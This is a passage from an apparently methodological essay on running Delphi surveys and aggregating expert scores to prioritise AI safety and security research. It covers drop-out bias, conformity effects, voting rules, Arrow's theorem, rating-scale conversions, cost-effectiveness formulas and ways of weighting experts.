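Drop-out is most harmful when people who disagree with the majority are more likely to leave, because agreement then appears to grow. Suppose 85 of 100 experts rate an item within one point of the median, which falls short of a 90% criterion for consensus. By the last round, 21 experts have left, including 8 of the 15 dissenters. Now 72 of the remaining 79 (91%) are within one point, so the item meets the criterion although nobody has changed a rating.

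An organiser can check whether dropouts may have skewed the result by comparing the first-round scores of those who left with those of the people who stayed. If the scores differ, the report should give the result with and without the leavers' last answers. To keep people in the survey, Shang recommends telling them at the start how much time it will take, leaving little time between rounds and sending reminders. In the 2020 study, reminders brought in nine of the fifteen first-round answers and seven of the twelve sets of ratings.

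### When to stop

Most classic Delphi surveys have two or three rounds, according to Shang. Organisers can fix the number in advance, as Saeri and colleagues did, or continue until the answers meet a criterion. Fixing the number makes the survey easier to plan, and experts know how many rounds they are agreeing to.

Stopping only when the panel reaches consensus is risky, because it gives organisers a reason to keep asking until dissenters give in or leave. It also fails if panellists disagree about values, because another round is unlikely to settle that.

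Stopping when the answers are stable avoids both problems. The organisers could, for example, end the survey once fewer than 15% of the ratings change between rounds, whether or not the experts agree. In the example with the pre-filled form, however, this rule would end the survey after the first revision, because only 10% of the ratings changed. With the empty form, 40% changed, so the survey would continue. Organisers who use this rule therefore need a form that makes the experts answer again.

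### Learning or conformity

When experts' scores move closer together, they may have learned something from each other, or they may just dislike standing alone. The narrower spread can't tell us which. Suppose every expert moves the same fraction *a* of the way towards the group's average:

new answer = (1 − a) × old answer + a × group average

The spread of answers shrinks but the average stays the same, so a panel can converge completely without becoming more accurate.

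In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in a year, and to answer each question five times. Only some students saw other people's answers between attempts. Their estimates converged and they became more confident, but their collective estimates did not become more accurate, which would be a bad outcome for a panel that advises a funder.

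Becker, Brackbill and Centola reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). In their online experiment, people in groups of 40 made estimates and revised them after seeing the average answer of a few others. The group average became more accurate because people with less accurate first answers tended to revise more than those who were nearly right.

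For example, suppose the true value is 100 and three people estimate 100, 110 and 180, which averages 130. If each person moves halfway to the average, the average stays at 130. If the two more accurate people move only a tenth of the way and the least accurate moves halfway, the new estimates are 103, 112 and 155, and the average falls to about 123.

Becker and colleagues also tested networks in which everyone could see one person's answer. Those groups moved towards that person's estimate, and became more accurate only if it lay in the direction of the true answer. This supports anonymity in a Delphi, since a named comment from a leading researcher could influence the panel in the same way.

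Both experiments used questions with known answers. For research priorities, it matters greatly whether the experts who hold firm know more than those who change their answers, and grant review gives some reason to doubt that they do. In *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) had 277 medical school faculty members review early-stage research proposals, then showed them made-up scores attributed to anonymous "other reviewers". These scores contained no information about the proposals, but many reviewers changed their own scores anyway. Women did so 13% more often than men, and very highly cited reviewers did so 24% less often than others. So even in an anonymous process, some people's first opinions count for more in the final result, for reasons that may have little to do with the proposal.

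*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 369 reviewers, who lowered their scores more after seeing worse ones than they raised them after seeing better ones. Suppose two experts give an unusual research area a 2 and a 4. If the first goes up by half a point and the second comes down by a whole point, the average falls from 3 to 2.75. Over several rounds, a Delphi survey could lower the scores of areas that experts disagree on, which probably include new ideas. This is a good reason to publish the first-round scores next to the final ones, though I don't think it is a reason to avoid feedback.

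Organisers can look for learning by asking everyone who changes a score to say why. "I hadn't known that developers already do this" or "I misread the item" suggests learning, while "I was an outlier" suggests conformity. They could also show a random half of the panel only the written reasons and the other half only the scores. If people who see only the scores change their answers just as much, the arguments probably aren't causing the changes.

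### Whose answers to show

Members of a panel that spans several professions can see one overall summary, a separate summary for each profession, or only the answers from their own profession. Two sets of trials in medicine tested this choice with patients and health professionals, who rated which outcomes or pieces of information were essential.

*Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback within Delphi surveys* (Brookes et al., 2016) compared two kinds of feedback given to patients and professionals before the second round. In each survey, a random half of the participants saw only their own group's ratings, and the other half saw both groups' ratings separately. People changed their ratings about equally often in both conditions, but between 3% and 22% of the items were kept under one kind of feedback and dropped under the other. On a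 list of 105 research areas, that would be between 3 and 23 areas. Patients and professionals agreed on 74% to 94% of the items if they had seen both groups' ratings, and on 65% to 82% if they had seen only their own group's.

MacLennan and colleagues (2018) compared three kinds of feedback in a survey on prostate cancer and found no evidence that the kind of feedback made a difference. As their title states, the participants largely agreed from the start, so feedback had little to change.

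AI safety panels that include company researchers, academics and officials are more likely to have real differences of opinion. A separate histogram of scores for each group would let a company researcher see, for example, that academics score an area much higher, and the comments might explain why. Each group needs enough members so that its histogram doesn't reveal how individuals scored.

### Delphi or nominal group

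In the English experiment with family doctors and mental health professionals, some groups met (nominal groups) and others only answered questionnaires (Delphi groups), all rating the same treatments. Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2006) compared them in *A comparison of formal consensus methods used for developing clinical guidelines*. The nominal groups agreed more closely and understood their disagreements better. The Delphi groups, which were larger, gave more reliable ratings, meaning that similar groups reached more similar results.

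In a nominal group meeting, someone can ask what an item means and get an answer at once, but a result from seven people depends heavily on which seven came. A nominal group therefore suits the early work of finding ideas, clarifying their wording and discovering misunderstandings. A Delphi suits scoring a long list with a panel that is large, scattered or very unequal in status. It is a poor choice if the items are still vague, because it can take a month to discover a misunderstanding, or if the funder has to decide within weeks.

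Organisers can also combine these methods. In the RAND appropriateness method, as Shang describes it, experts give ratings by questionnaire and then meet to discuss them. For AI safety research, a few nominal groups could write the list of research areas, a Delphi panel could score it, and a short meeting could discuss the ten areas with the most widely spread scores. Organisers could also use policy Delphi, a variant designed to draw out disagreement, for those ten.

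### What language models have added

In the MIT-Queensland Delphi, a language model summarised the experts' comments. A summary helps because few experts would have read the reasons written by all 272 people, but they read the summary first, and its wording can influence them. The summary for the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals included the phrase "skepticism dominates" about pragmatic mitigations. Experts could check it against twelve comments available underneath. Organisers who use such summaries should always include the original comments.

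*The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) gives an AI model a larger role. The model summarises the published evidence and answers the questionnaire alongside a small panel of senior experts, while a human facilitator compares their reasoning. Speed and Metwally worked at Google Research and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has since been succeeded by newer models.

They first tested whether Gemini could reproduce the conclusions of six published expert panels and guidelines on subjects such as concussion and back pain. The results section reports full agreement on 38 of 40 statements, or 95%, but the discussion gives 84% of 32. They told Gemini to use only evidence from before each publication, but the published conclusions may well have been in its training data, and an instruction can't remove what a model has learned.

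Their second test is more convincing because the human answers were new. Six sleep specialists and Gemini rated the same 20 statements about chronic insomnia without seeing each other's answers. Gemini's rating fell on the same side as the panel's majority on 19 of them. The exception was a statement about a newer class of sleeping drugs, which Gemini endorsed without reservation while the specialists worried about the lack of long-term data. Gemini also gave no reasons based on experience or practicality, though the specialists often did.

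A match on 19 of 20 may be less impressive than it sounds, because if experts agree with most statements, a model that answers "agree" every time will also match them most of the time. In a later part of the study, on strength training, 82% of the senior experts' ratings were 4 or 5.

That later part also tested whether six experts are enough. Speed and Metwally report that the sixth expert added no new kind of reasoning, and that the panel reached some form of consensus on all 159 statements about strength training. The ratings varied for 94 of these, but the facilitator counted them as "conditional consensus" because the experts' reasons seemed compatible. The experts answered only once, so they did not revise their answers after feedback. The average score of six people is also unstable, even if they can supply all the main arguments.

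The study had no comparable panel without the model, so it can't show that Gemini improved the experts' judgments. It does support using a model to prepare an evidence summary before the first round, where it can most easily save experts time. Organisers of an AI safety Delphi could also have a model group the open answers, if a person checks the groups against the original text. I would leave the model's own scores out of the average because they would add one more vote based on the published literature, which the experts have mostly read, and because the company that built the model may have a stake in which safety research gets funded.

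## Turning individual scores into a ranking

Once the experts have answered, the organiser has a table of scores, with a row for each expert and a column for each research area, and needs a rule to turn it into a ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the study of such rules in the eighteenth century. No known rule suits every purpose, and different rules can rank different research areas first from the same scores.

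### Six rules on one set of ballots

Suppose nine experts rank three research areas and also score them from 1 to 5.

| Experts | Order | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | B, C, A | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | C, B, A | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Six common rules give these results:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 4 | 3 | 2 | A |
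| Borda count | 8 | 12 | 7 | B |
| Pairwise majority (contests won) | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Mean score | 3.67 | 3.22 | 2.89 | A |
| Median score | 3 | 3 | 4 | C |
| Share scoring it 4 or 5 | 44% | 33% | 56% | C |

Pairwise majority compares the areas two at a time, and the one that more experts prefer wins. B beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. A therefore loses to both of the others, even though it has the most first choices.

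Counting only first choices may suit a funder who can pay for a single area, but it ignores the five experts who put A last. The Borda count uses the whole ballot and treats every step down it as equally large. This is wrong for A's four supporters, who score A three points above B but B only one point above C. Pairwise majority makes no assumption about the size of the steps, so five experts with a slight preference outvote four with a strong one.

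The mean takes strength of opinion into account, but it assumes that the step from 4 to 5 is worth as much as the step from 1 to 2, and that one expert's 4 means the same as another's. The median requires only the second assumption. But it produces many ties, because the median of scores from 1 to 5 can take only nine values (counting half-points), and the IAPS survey ranked 76 areas.

The share of experts who score an area at or above a threshold is easy to explain to a funder. For example, 56% of the experts gave area C a 4 or higher. But this measure counts a 4 the same as a 5, and a 1 the same as a 3. If every expert gave one area a 5 and another a 4, the two would tie at 100%, even though every expert preferred the first.

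These scores are an extreme case, chosen to make the rules disagree. All six rules count every expert equally, and unequal weights could change the results.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. He called the result the "general possibility" theorem, though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes, most people know it as the impossibility theorem. It applies when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. The rule receives a complete ranking from each voter, possibly with ties, and has to meet four conditions:

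- It works for every possible combination of rankings and always returns a complete, consistent group ranking. If the group places A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it must place A at least as high as C.
- If every voter ranks one option above another, the group does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how the voters order those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
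- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose every strict preference becomes the group's.

Arrow showed that these four conditions contradict one another.

The Borda count fails the third one. In the example above, A beats C by 8 points to 7. Now suppose another funder pays for B, so the organiser removes it from the list. With only two areas left, A gets 4 points and C gets 5. The group's order of A and C has reversed, even though no expert has changed their mind about them.

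Pairwise majority meets the independence condition but doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose three experts rank the areas A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This cycle is known as Condorcet's paradox, and a funder can't use it to rank the areas.

Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, connects the paradox to a result by the economist Duncan Black, which gives a condition that rules out cycles like this. Suppose the options lie along a line, and each expert likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. With an odd number of experts, pairwise majority then always gives an order, and the winner is the favourite of the expert in the middle. The nine ballots fit this pattern. A might be work on problems in today's models, C work on problems in much later ones, and B something in between.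 Counting from the A end, the fifth of the nine experts prefers B, so B wins. Real panels disagree about more than the time scale, so an organiser can't rely on their ballots fitting this pattern.

Arrow's theorem means that an organiser has to choose which condition to give up. One who picks the Borda count, for example, should fix the list before the vote and recalculate if an item later drops out. The theorem does not imply that every group ranking is arbitrary or that all rules are equally bad. If the experts mostly agree, most rules will produce nearly the same order.

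The theorem doesn't seem to apply to ratings, because they contain information that rankings lack. Removing B from the table leaves the means of A and C at 3.67 and 2.89. Both the mean and the median meet all four conditions if we restate independence in terms of scores instead of rankings.

Scores avoid Arrow's impossibility only if experts use the scale in the same way. Morreau observes, in an essay on grading in groups, that people interpret grades somewhat differently. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility still holds if each expert's scores measure how strongly that expert feels, but we can't compare strengths between experts. Experts may also break the independence condition themselves. Someone who has just given B a 5 might give A a lower score than they would have on a questionnaire without B. Clear definitions of each score and anchor items that everyone rates help with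 both problems, but won't make the scores perfectly comparable.

### How much more is a 5 worth than a 4?

Experts at the AI Security Priorities workshop rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Before averaging, Gekker and colleagues converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, based on the wording of the scoring guide. A 5 then counted ten times as much as a 4, and a 1 counted against the project.

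The conversion decided which of two leading projects came out ahead. The national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI assets ranked first on importance. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect model weights and code while a system is running, ranked fourth. The published tables give averages and standard deviations instead of individual ratings, but we can work out the ratings from these figures. With at most 14 participants, the deterrence strategy's average of 46.89 fits nine ratings that add up to 422. Using the five permitted values, nine ratings can add up to 422 only if they are four 100s, two 10s, two 1s and a 0.

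| Project | Reconstructed ratings | Mean, 1 to 5 | Mean, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | four 5s, two 4s, two 3s, one 2 | 4.00 | 46.89 |
| Confidential computing | four 5s, seven 4s | 4.36 | 42.73 |

This is a reconstruction, not published data. It reproduces both standard deviations on the converted scale. On the original scale, it matches the published standard deviation for deterrence but gives 0.50 for confidential computing, where the published figure is 0.52. Removing one rating of 4 would leave ten ratings and give 0.52, so perhaps the published calculation left out one rating.

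Confidential computing ranks higher on the original scale because everyone who rated it gave it at least a 4, while a third of those who rated the deterrence strategy gave it a 3 or less. On the converted scale, nearly all the points come from 5s. Each project got four 5s, but deterrence has the higher average because only nine people rated it, compared with eleven for confidential computing.

According to the reconstruction, five of the 14 participants did not rate the project that finished first. If two of them had given it a 4, a favourable rating, its mean on the original scale would have stayed at 4.00. Its mean on the converted scale would have fallen to 40.18, moving the project from first place to fifth.

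Whether deterrence ranks above confidential computing depends on how much more a 5 is worth than the lower ratings. If each rating is worth twice the one below it, the ratings are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and confidential computing leads by 10.9 to 10.0. It still leads narrowly if the multiple is 4, but deterrence moves ahead once the multiple exceeds about 4.4. An organiser can publish this threshold next to a ranking, so that readers who think a 5 means "about twice as important as a 4" know which order to use.

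### The case for each scale

The converted scale is a reasonable choice if the best projects are many times more valuable than the merely good ones. Suppose half of a panel expects a project to be a breakthrough and rates it 5, while the other half expects nothing from it and rates it 2. Its mean rating is 3.5, lower than that of a project everyone rates 4, but on the converted scale the first project scores 50 and the second scores 10. A funder who supports many projects and wants the largest total effect should probably accept the risk and choose the first project, as long as the optimists are as credible as the pessimists.

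Calculating cost-effectiveness also requires a scale on which ratios are meaningful. If a project rated 4 for importance takes twice as much effort as one rated 2, they are equally cost-effective only if a 4 is worth twice as much as a 2. The labels 1 to 5 don't guarantee this, and converting them to amounts of value is an attempt to fix that.

The original scale is better at limiting the damage one rating can do. On the converted scale, a project that one expert rates 5 and nine experts rate 2 gets an average of 10, the same as a project that all ten experts rate 4. That 5 may come from the only person who understands the project, or from someone who misread it. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion may amplify extreme ratings. This seems a serious weakness with about ten ratings per project.

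An organiser could avoid guessing the multiple by asking experts for it directly. Each expert would compare a project with one familiar reference project and say whether it is worth half as much, twice as much or ten times as much. These answers are harder to give and will vary widely, but the average will use numbers the experts chose themselves.

### Combining two criteria

Most exercises ask about more than importance, so the organiser needs a second formula to combine the criteria.

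Adding the scores lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. An area with 5 for importance and 1 for tractability gets 6, and so does an area with two 3s. Multiplying them favours balanced scores, giving the first area 5 and the second 9. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the scores in the IAPS survey because they thought an area should do well on both criteria to deserve priority.

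But the product depends on the number at which the scale starts. IAPS respondents chose from five answers ranging from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and O'Brien and colleagues could have numbered these 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5. This would keep the means for each criterion in the same order but change the order of the products. The next table compares access control with iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for training stronger models using several copies of a weaker one.

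| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product, 1 to 5 | Product, 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 6.56 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.89 | 6.67 |

Access control wins if "Strongly Disagree" counts as 1 and loses if it counts as 0. Zero is arguably better for tractability, because an area where money would achieve nothing should get a product of zero no matter how important it is.

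Another decision is whether to average the scores before or after multiplying them. O'Brien and colleagues averaged first. Suppose one expert gives an area 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another gives it 1 and 5. Both means are 3, so the product is 9, even though each expert's own product is 5 and neither thinks the area is a good investment. Multiplying each expert's answers first avoids this, but it excludes anyone who answered only one of the two questions.

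### The workshop's cost-effectiveness formula

Gekker and colleagues used a ratio for the security projects:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Importance is the average score on the converted scale. Effort is the average of the estimates collected after the workshop and covers organisational complexity and coordination as well as money. For existing efforts, two researchers searched publications, company blogs, code repositories and other public sources from about the past five years. They counted an effort only if it was aimed specifically at the project and large enough to make substantial progress, which excluded student projects and hackathon demonstrations.

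The "+1" stands for the new effort that a funder might start. Gekker and colleagues had no information about how much each existing effort contributes, so they divided the project's value equally among the existing efforts and the new one. The new effort gets the full value if nobody else is working on the project, half if one other group is, and a tenth if nine others are.

The first few efforts therefore change the score the most. A single secret programme at an AI company would halve the score of a project that no one appears to be working on, whereas a tenth effort would lower a project's score by only 9%. The authors tried to find non-public work through informal inquiries but expect to have missed some. The formula also counts a small nonprofit and a huge government programme as one effort each, if both are large enough to qualify.

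Ratios can also produce misleading rankings when importance is negative, which this scale allows. Suppose experts rate two projects as equally harmful, with an average importance of −2. If one requires an effort of 2 and the other an effort of 10, and nobody is working on either, their scores are −1 and −0.2, so the project that wastes more effort ranks higher. An organiser can avoid this by removing projects with negative importance before dividing.

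### Why the resource hub came first

The most cost-effective project was a resource hub, an open collection of AI security tools, guidance and training materials. It scored 2.29 for cost-effectiveness but only 8.75 for importance, compared with 46.89 for the deterrence strategy.

Dividing a project's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives the denominator of the formula, effort times existing efforts plus one. The denominators below are approximate, especially the last one, because they are calculated from published scores that are rounded.

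| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Implied denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource hub | 8.75 | 2.29 | 4 |
| Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 | 21 |
| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 | 39 |
| National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 | 260 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | 2,100 |

The deterrence strategy is about five times as important as the hub, but its denominator is nearly 70 times as large. The hub ranks higher because it is easy to build and few others are building one.

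Its place also depends on one expert's rating. The published figures for the hub fit twelve ratings: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. The 5 contributes 100 of the 105 points. If that expert had given the hub a 4, its average importance would have fallen from 8.75 to 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness from 2.29 to about 0.33, and it would have dropped out of the top ten. Without that expert's rating, its average importance would have been 0.45.

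Using the original 1 to 5 scale would not have fixed this. The hub's mean rating on that scale is 2.75, and dividing it by the same small denominator gives 0.72. No other project with a published score could reach 0.72 even with a perfect 5, because the next smallest denominator is about 11.5. On a 1 to 5 scale, the best project can rate at most five times as high on importance as the worst, so differences in effort determine nearly all of the ranking. The converted scale lets importance matter more, but one enthusiastic expert can then supply most of a project's importance score.

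### Two top tens with little in common

Gekker and colleagues selected the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective of the 68 projects. They report that only two, the auditing protocols and the risk management framework for AI agents, were on both lists. Two random lists of ten would share 1.5 projects on average, so being among the most important hardly improved a project's chances of being among the most cost-effective.

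This happens because the denominators vary far more than the importance scores. Among the 20 projects with published scores, the highest importance score is about five times the lowest, but the largest denominator is several hundred times the smallest, so dividing by the denominator nearly erases the order by importance. Many of the most important projects, such as confidential computing and tamper-proof hardware for model weights, have very large denominators because they are difficult, already have several groups working on them, or both.

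Even the count of two depends on how the organisers edited the lists. The risk management framework ranked eleventh by importance score, but moved into the top ten when the organisers merged three projects on sharing information and incidents, two of which had been in the top ten. The auditing protocols had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, but the published top ten leaves them out and gives the last place to background checks for sensitive staff, which came eleventh. A funder who reads only that list will miss the auditing protocols, which have the strongest claim to be both important and cost-effective.

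It would be safer to publish one table showing each project's importance, the effort it requires and how many existing efforts address it. A philanthropist with a small budget could then look for cheap projects, and a government could look at the expensive ones that nobody else can afford.

### Where to draw the line

Many panels need only a list of items that enough experts consider important, not a full ranking. To produce that list, they have to choose a scale and a consensus criterion. Health researchers have tested both choices on panels that decide which outcomes clinical trials should measure, and their results suggest that the cut-off usually matters more than the type of average.

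Webbe, Allin and colleagues (2023), in *How to reach agreement*, reanalysed two Delphi surveys about the care of newborn babies. They ranked the outcomes by mean score, median score and the share of participants who scored the outcome 7 or more out of 9. The three rankings were very similar, with correlations above 0.9, and agreed most on the highest-ranked outcomes. In the middle of the lists, the ranking by median differed most from the other two.

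They then applied nine consensus criteria from published studies to the same scores. In the larger survey, with 114 outcomes, the strictest criterion selected 5 and the two loosest selected 44. The strictest required more than 90% of participants to score an outcome above 7, while one of the loosest required only that every group's median be at least 7. The panel had chosen 12 outcomes at its final meeting. No criterion reproduced the final list exactly in either survey, and the criterion that came closest in one was among the worst in the other.

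For example, in the reconstructed ratings from the AI safety workshop, if the organisers had required 70% of raters to give a project at least a 4, confidential computing would have passed with 100%, while the deterrence strategy, their most important project, would have failed with 67%.

Changing the rating scale can have an equally large effect. *Delphi procedure in core outcome set development* (De Meyer, Kottner and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in which 57 participants rated 58 outcomes for a skin condition. Half the participants were randomly assigned to a three-point scale and half to a nine-point scale. The three-point group rated 13 outcomes as critical, and the nine-point group rated 24 as critical. De Meyer and colleagues suggest using the nine-point scale to prepare a further round or meeting and the three-point scale for the final decision.

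Two groups can also differ by chance. *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies* (Lange, Kopkow and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by having the same patients use every scale. In the first survey, 87 patients waiting for knee replacements rated 19 possible goals for the operation on three-point, five-point and nine-point scales. The table shows, for each scale, how many goals enough patients placed in the top category.

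| Share of patients required | Three-point scale | Five-point scale | Nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 60% | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| More than 75% | 14 | 6 | 15 |
| More than 90% | 4 | 0 | 11 |

The order of the goals changed much less. The same four goals, including a shorter hospital stay and being able to work, ranked lowest on all three scales. A funder who wanted the patients' top three goals would have received fairly similar lists from each scale, but one who wanted every goal with 75% support would have received 6 or 15 goals, depending on the scale.

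A finer scale can also select fewer items. *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development* (Remus, Smith and Wuytack, 2021) reports a Delphi survey on pelvic pain that randomly assigned participants to a five-point or a nine-point scale. After three rounds, about twice as many outcomes met the criterion on the five-point scale as on the nine-point one, the opposite of what Lange and colleagues found. The results probably differ because Remus and colleagues counted the top two of five answers as a high rating, while Lange and colleagues counted only the top one, "very important". Both counted the top three of nine. An organiser who changes the scale therefore also has to reconsider which answers count as support.

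Some research panels select a fixed number of items instead of setting a threshold. *Establishing key research questions for the implementation of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* describes this as the usual difference between Delphi surveys used to set research priorities and those used to write consensus statements, and its organisers decided in advance to select ten questions. A fixed number keeps the list short however generously panellists rate. But the tenth and eleventh items may be nearly tied, as they were in the security workshop, with cost-effectiveness scores of 0.51 and 0.48.

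Organisers who choose a rule after seeing the scores can often find one that selects their favourites. Grant, Booth and Khodyakov (2018) studied this problem in Delphi surveys in *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining*, and Webbe and colleagues cite their paper as evidence that changing the consensus criterion can substantially alter research priorities. Organisers can prevent this by publishing the scale, the formula and the cut-off before the first round. They can also test these on made-up scores, including an area that one expert scores high and everyone else scores low, and check whether they would defend the result.

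## Giving experts different weights

The rules for combining scores described so far count every expert equally. An organiser may instead want to give more weight to experts who know the subject better, have been right before, or come from a sector that sent few people. There are at least six ways to set the weights, and each makes sense only if a certain condition holds, which the organiser should check.

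| Weights | Sensible if |
|---|---|
| One expert, one vote | The organisers invited the right mix of people |
| Equal weight per sector | Each sector deserves the same say, however few of its people came |
| Self-rated expertise | People who claim to know more really do |
| Reputation | Colleagues can tell who is usually right |
| Measured accuracy | Experts who do well on test questions also judge research well |
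| The funder's choice | The funder knows whom to trust |

Weights change an area's average only if the experts who gain weight score it differently from those who lose it. An organiser should therefore calculate the ranking with equal weights first, then compare it with the rankings under other weights. If the order barely changes, there is no need to debate the weights.

### One vote each or one vote per sector

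Suppose 14 experts score a research area. Seven people from industry give it a 3, while four officials and three people from civil society give it a 5. (The AI Security Priorities workshop had this mix of sectors, but the scores are imaginary.)

- One vote each: (7 × 3 + 4 × 5 + 3 × 5) / 14 = 4.00
- One vote per sector: (3 + 5 + 5) / 3 = 4.33

A rival area that averages 4.2 in all three sectors wins under the first rule, which gives industry 50% of the total weight, and loses under the second, which gives it 33%. The first area beats this rival whenever industry has less than 40% of the weight. An organiser can publish this threshold so that readers can see which area to prefer, given how much influence they think industry deserves.

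Sector weights give a few people a lot of influence. Each civil-society expert counts for 11% of the result here, and each industry expert for 5%. If one of the three civil-society experts misread the question and answered 1, the area's average would fall by 0.44 points to 3.89, and it would rank below the competing area. If all experts had equal weight, the same mistake would lower the average by 0.29 points.

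The result also depends on what counts as a sector. If the organiser splits industry into AI developers and security companies, and both groups average 3, the mean of the four sectors is 4.0 and the rival wins again. An organiser who wants sector weights should therefore define the sectors before anyone votes.

Giving each sector one vote makes most sense when sectors have conflicting interests, because it stops the largest sector from outvoting the rest. If the sectors differ only by chance, it just makes the averages less reliable.

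### Self-rated expertise and reputation

Many exercises already use self-rated expertise to filter respondents. Respondents to the IAPS survey and the MIT-Queensland Delphi rated only the areas or risks they claimed to know about, which in effect gave everyone else a weight of zero. Leaving out people who can't answer a question is reasonable, but weighting the rest by how expert they feel is harder to justify.

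*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested how well experts can predict their own and each other's accuracy. The study involved 123 people from fields such as public health, biosecurity and ecology, in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. Participants briefly described their experience, then privately predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how well they and each of the others would do on test questions. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their field, saw the group's answers, usually discussed them, and answered again.

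People rated themselves much as their colleagues rated them, with an overall correlation of 0.85. This held even in workshops where most participants had only just met. In all six workshops, colleagues gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Burgman and colleagues correlated the rating each person received from others with the size of that person's errors, so a negative correlation means that highly rated people tended to be closer to the truth. The correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 in the first round and from −0.47 to 0.12 in the second, and none was statistically significant.

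Highly rated people may still have been slightly more accurate. The six second-round correlations average about −0.2, and each workshop had 13 to 25 participants, too few to detect a modest relationship. But weights based on something so loosely related to accuracy would mostly add noise.

Burgman and colleagues also found that the group's average was usually at least as accurate as the answers of its most highly rated member. The comparison slightly favours the group, because it uses the individual's answers from before discussion and the group's from after, and discussion improved average accuracy in every workshop. Even so, the finding gives an organiser little reason to let one famous researcher overrule a panel.

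Self-ratings have done poorly in ranking tasks too. Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012) asked people to put items in order, such as American holidays by date, and used a statistical model to estimate each person's knowledge from the order they gave. The model's estimates matched people's actual accuracy better than their self-ratings did, whether people rated themselves before or after the task. Such models treat someone whose order is far from the group's common order as less knowledgeable, which works for holidays because they have a correct order. On an AI safety panel, the model would also give little weight to someone who ranks areas differently because of unusual values, or because they know something the others don't.

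Gruning and Krueger note in the *Journal of Expertise* that confidence is a valid sign of expertise where people get quick and accurate feedback, as weather forecasters do. Someone who recommended interpretability research five years ago has received no such feedback on how much harm it prevented.

Weighting by self-rated expertise can also magnify experts' bias towards their own field. Suppose four specialists rate their expertise at 8 out of 10 and give their own area a 5, while six outsiders rate their expertise at 4 and give the area a 3. The area averages 3.8 with equal weights and 4.14 with weights based on self-ratings. The organiser can't tell from the self-ratings whether the specialists are right.

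### Measuring accuracy with the classical model

If neither self-ratings nor reputation will do, an organiser can test the experts. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the classical model, or Cooke's method, as the best-known way to base experts' weights on their performance. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed it with colleagues in the 1980s, mainly for technical risks. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain how it works:

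1. **Write test questions.** The organiser mixes the real questions with others from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the organiser knows them or soon will.
2. **Ask for ranges.** Experts don't give a single number. In a study of Asian carp, an invasive fish, each expert gave a middle estimate, a low value and a high value, as *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* explains. The expert should think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low value and a 5% chance of being above the high one, so the range should contain it 90% of the time.
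3. **Score statistical accuracy.** This is the calibration score. Roughly, it is the probability that someone whose ranges really were 90% ranges would do at least this badly by chance. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means the expert's probabilities are almost certainly wrong.
4. **Score information.** Narrow ranges score higher than wide ones, because an expert who says that a cost will be between $1 and $1 trillion is safe but useless.
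5. **Apply a cut-off.** Experts whose statistical accuracy is too low get no weight, however narrow their ranges. A computer tries different cut-offs and picks the one that gives the combined panel the best score.
6. **Calculate the weights.** Each remaining expert's weight is proportional to statistical accuracy times information. The panel's answer to each real question is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities.

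Here is an example with three experts and ten test questions. The statistical accuracy scores come from the usual chi-squared approximation, assuming that the true values fall equally often above and below each expert's middle estimates. The information scores are made up, and the cut-off is 0.05.

| Expert | True values outside the 90% range | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
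|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 77% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 23% |
| C | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges and would probably have sounded the most convincing in a meeting. If A, B and C put an event's probability at 20%, 60% and 90%, the panel's weighted estimate is 29%, compared with 57% with equal weights.

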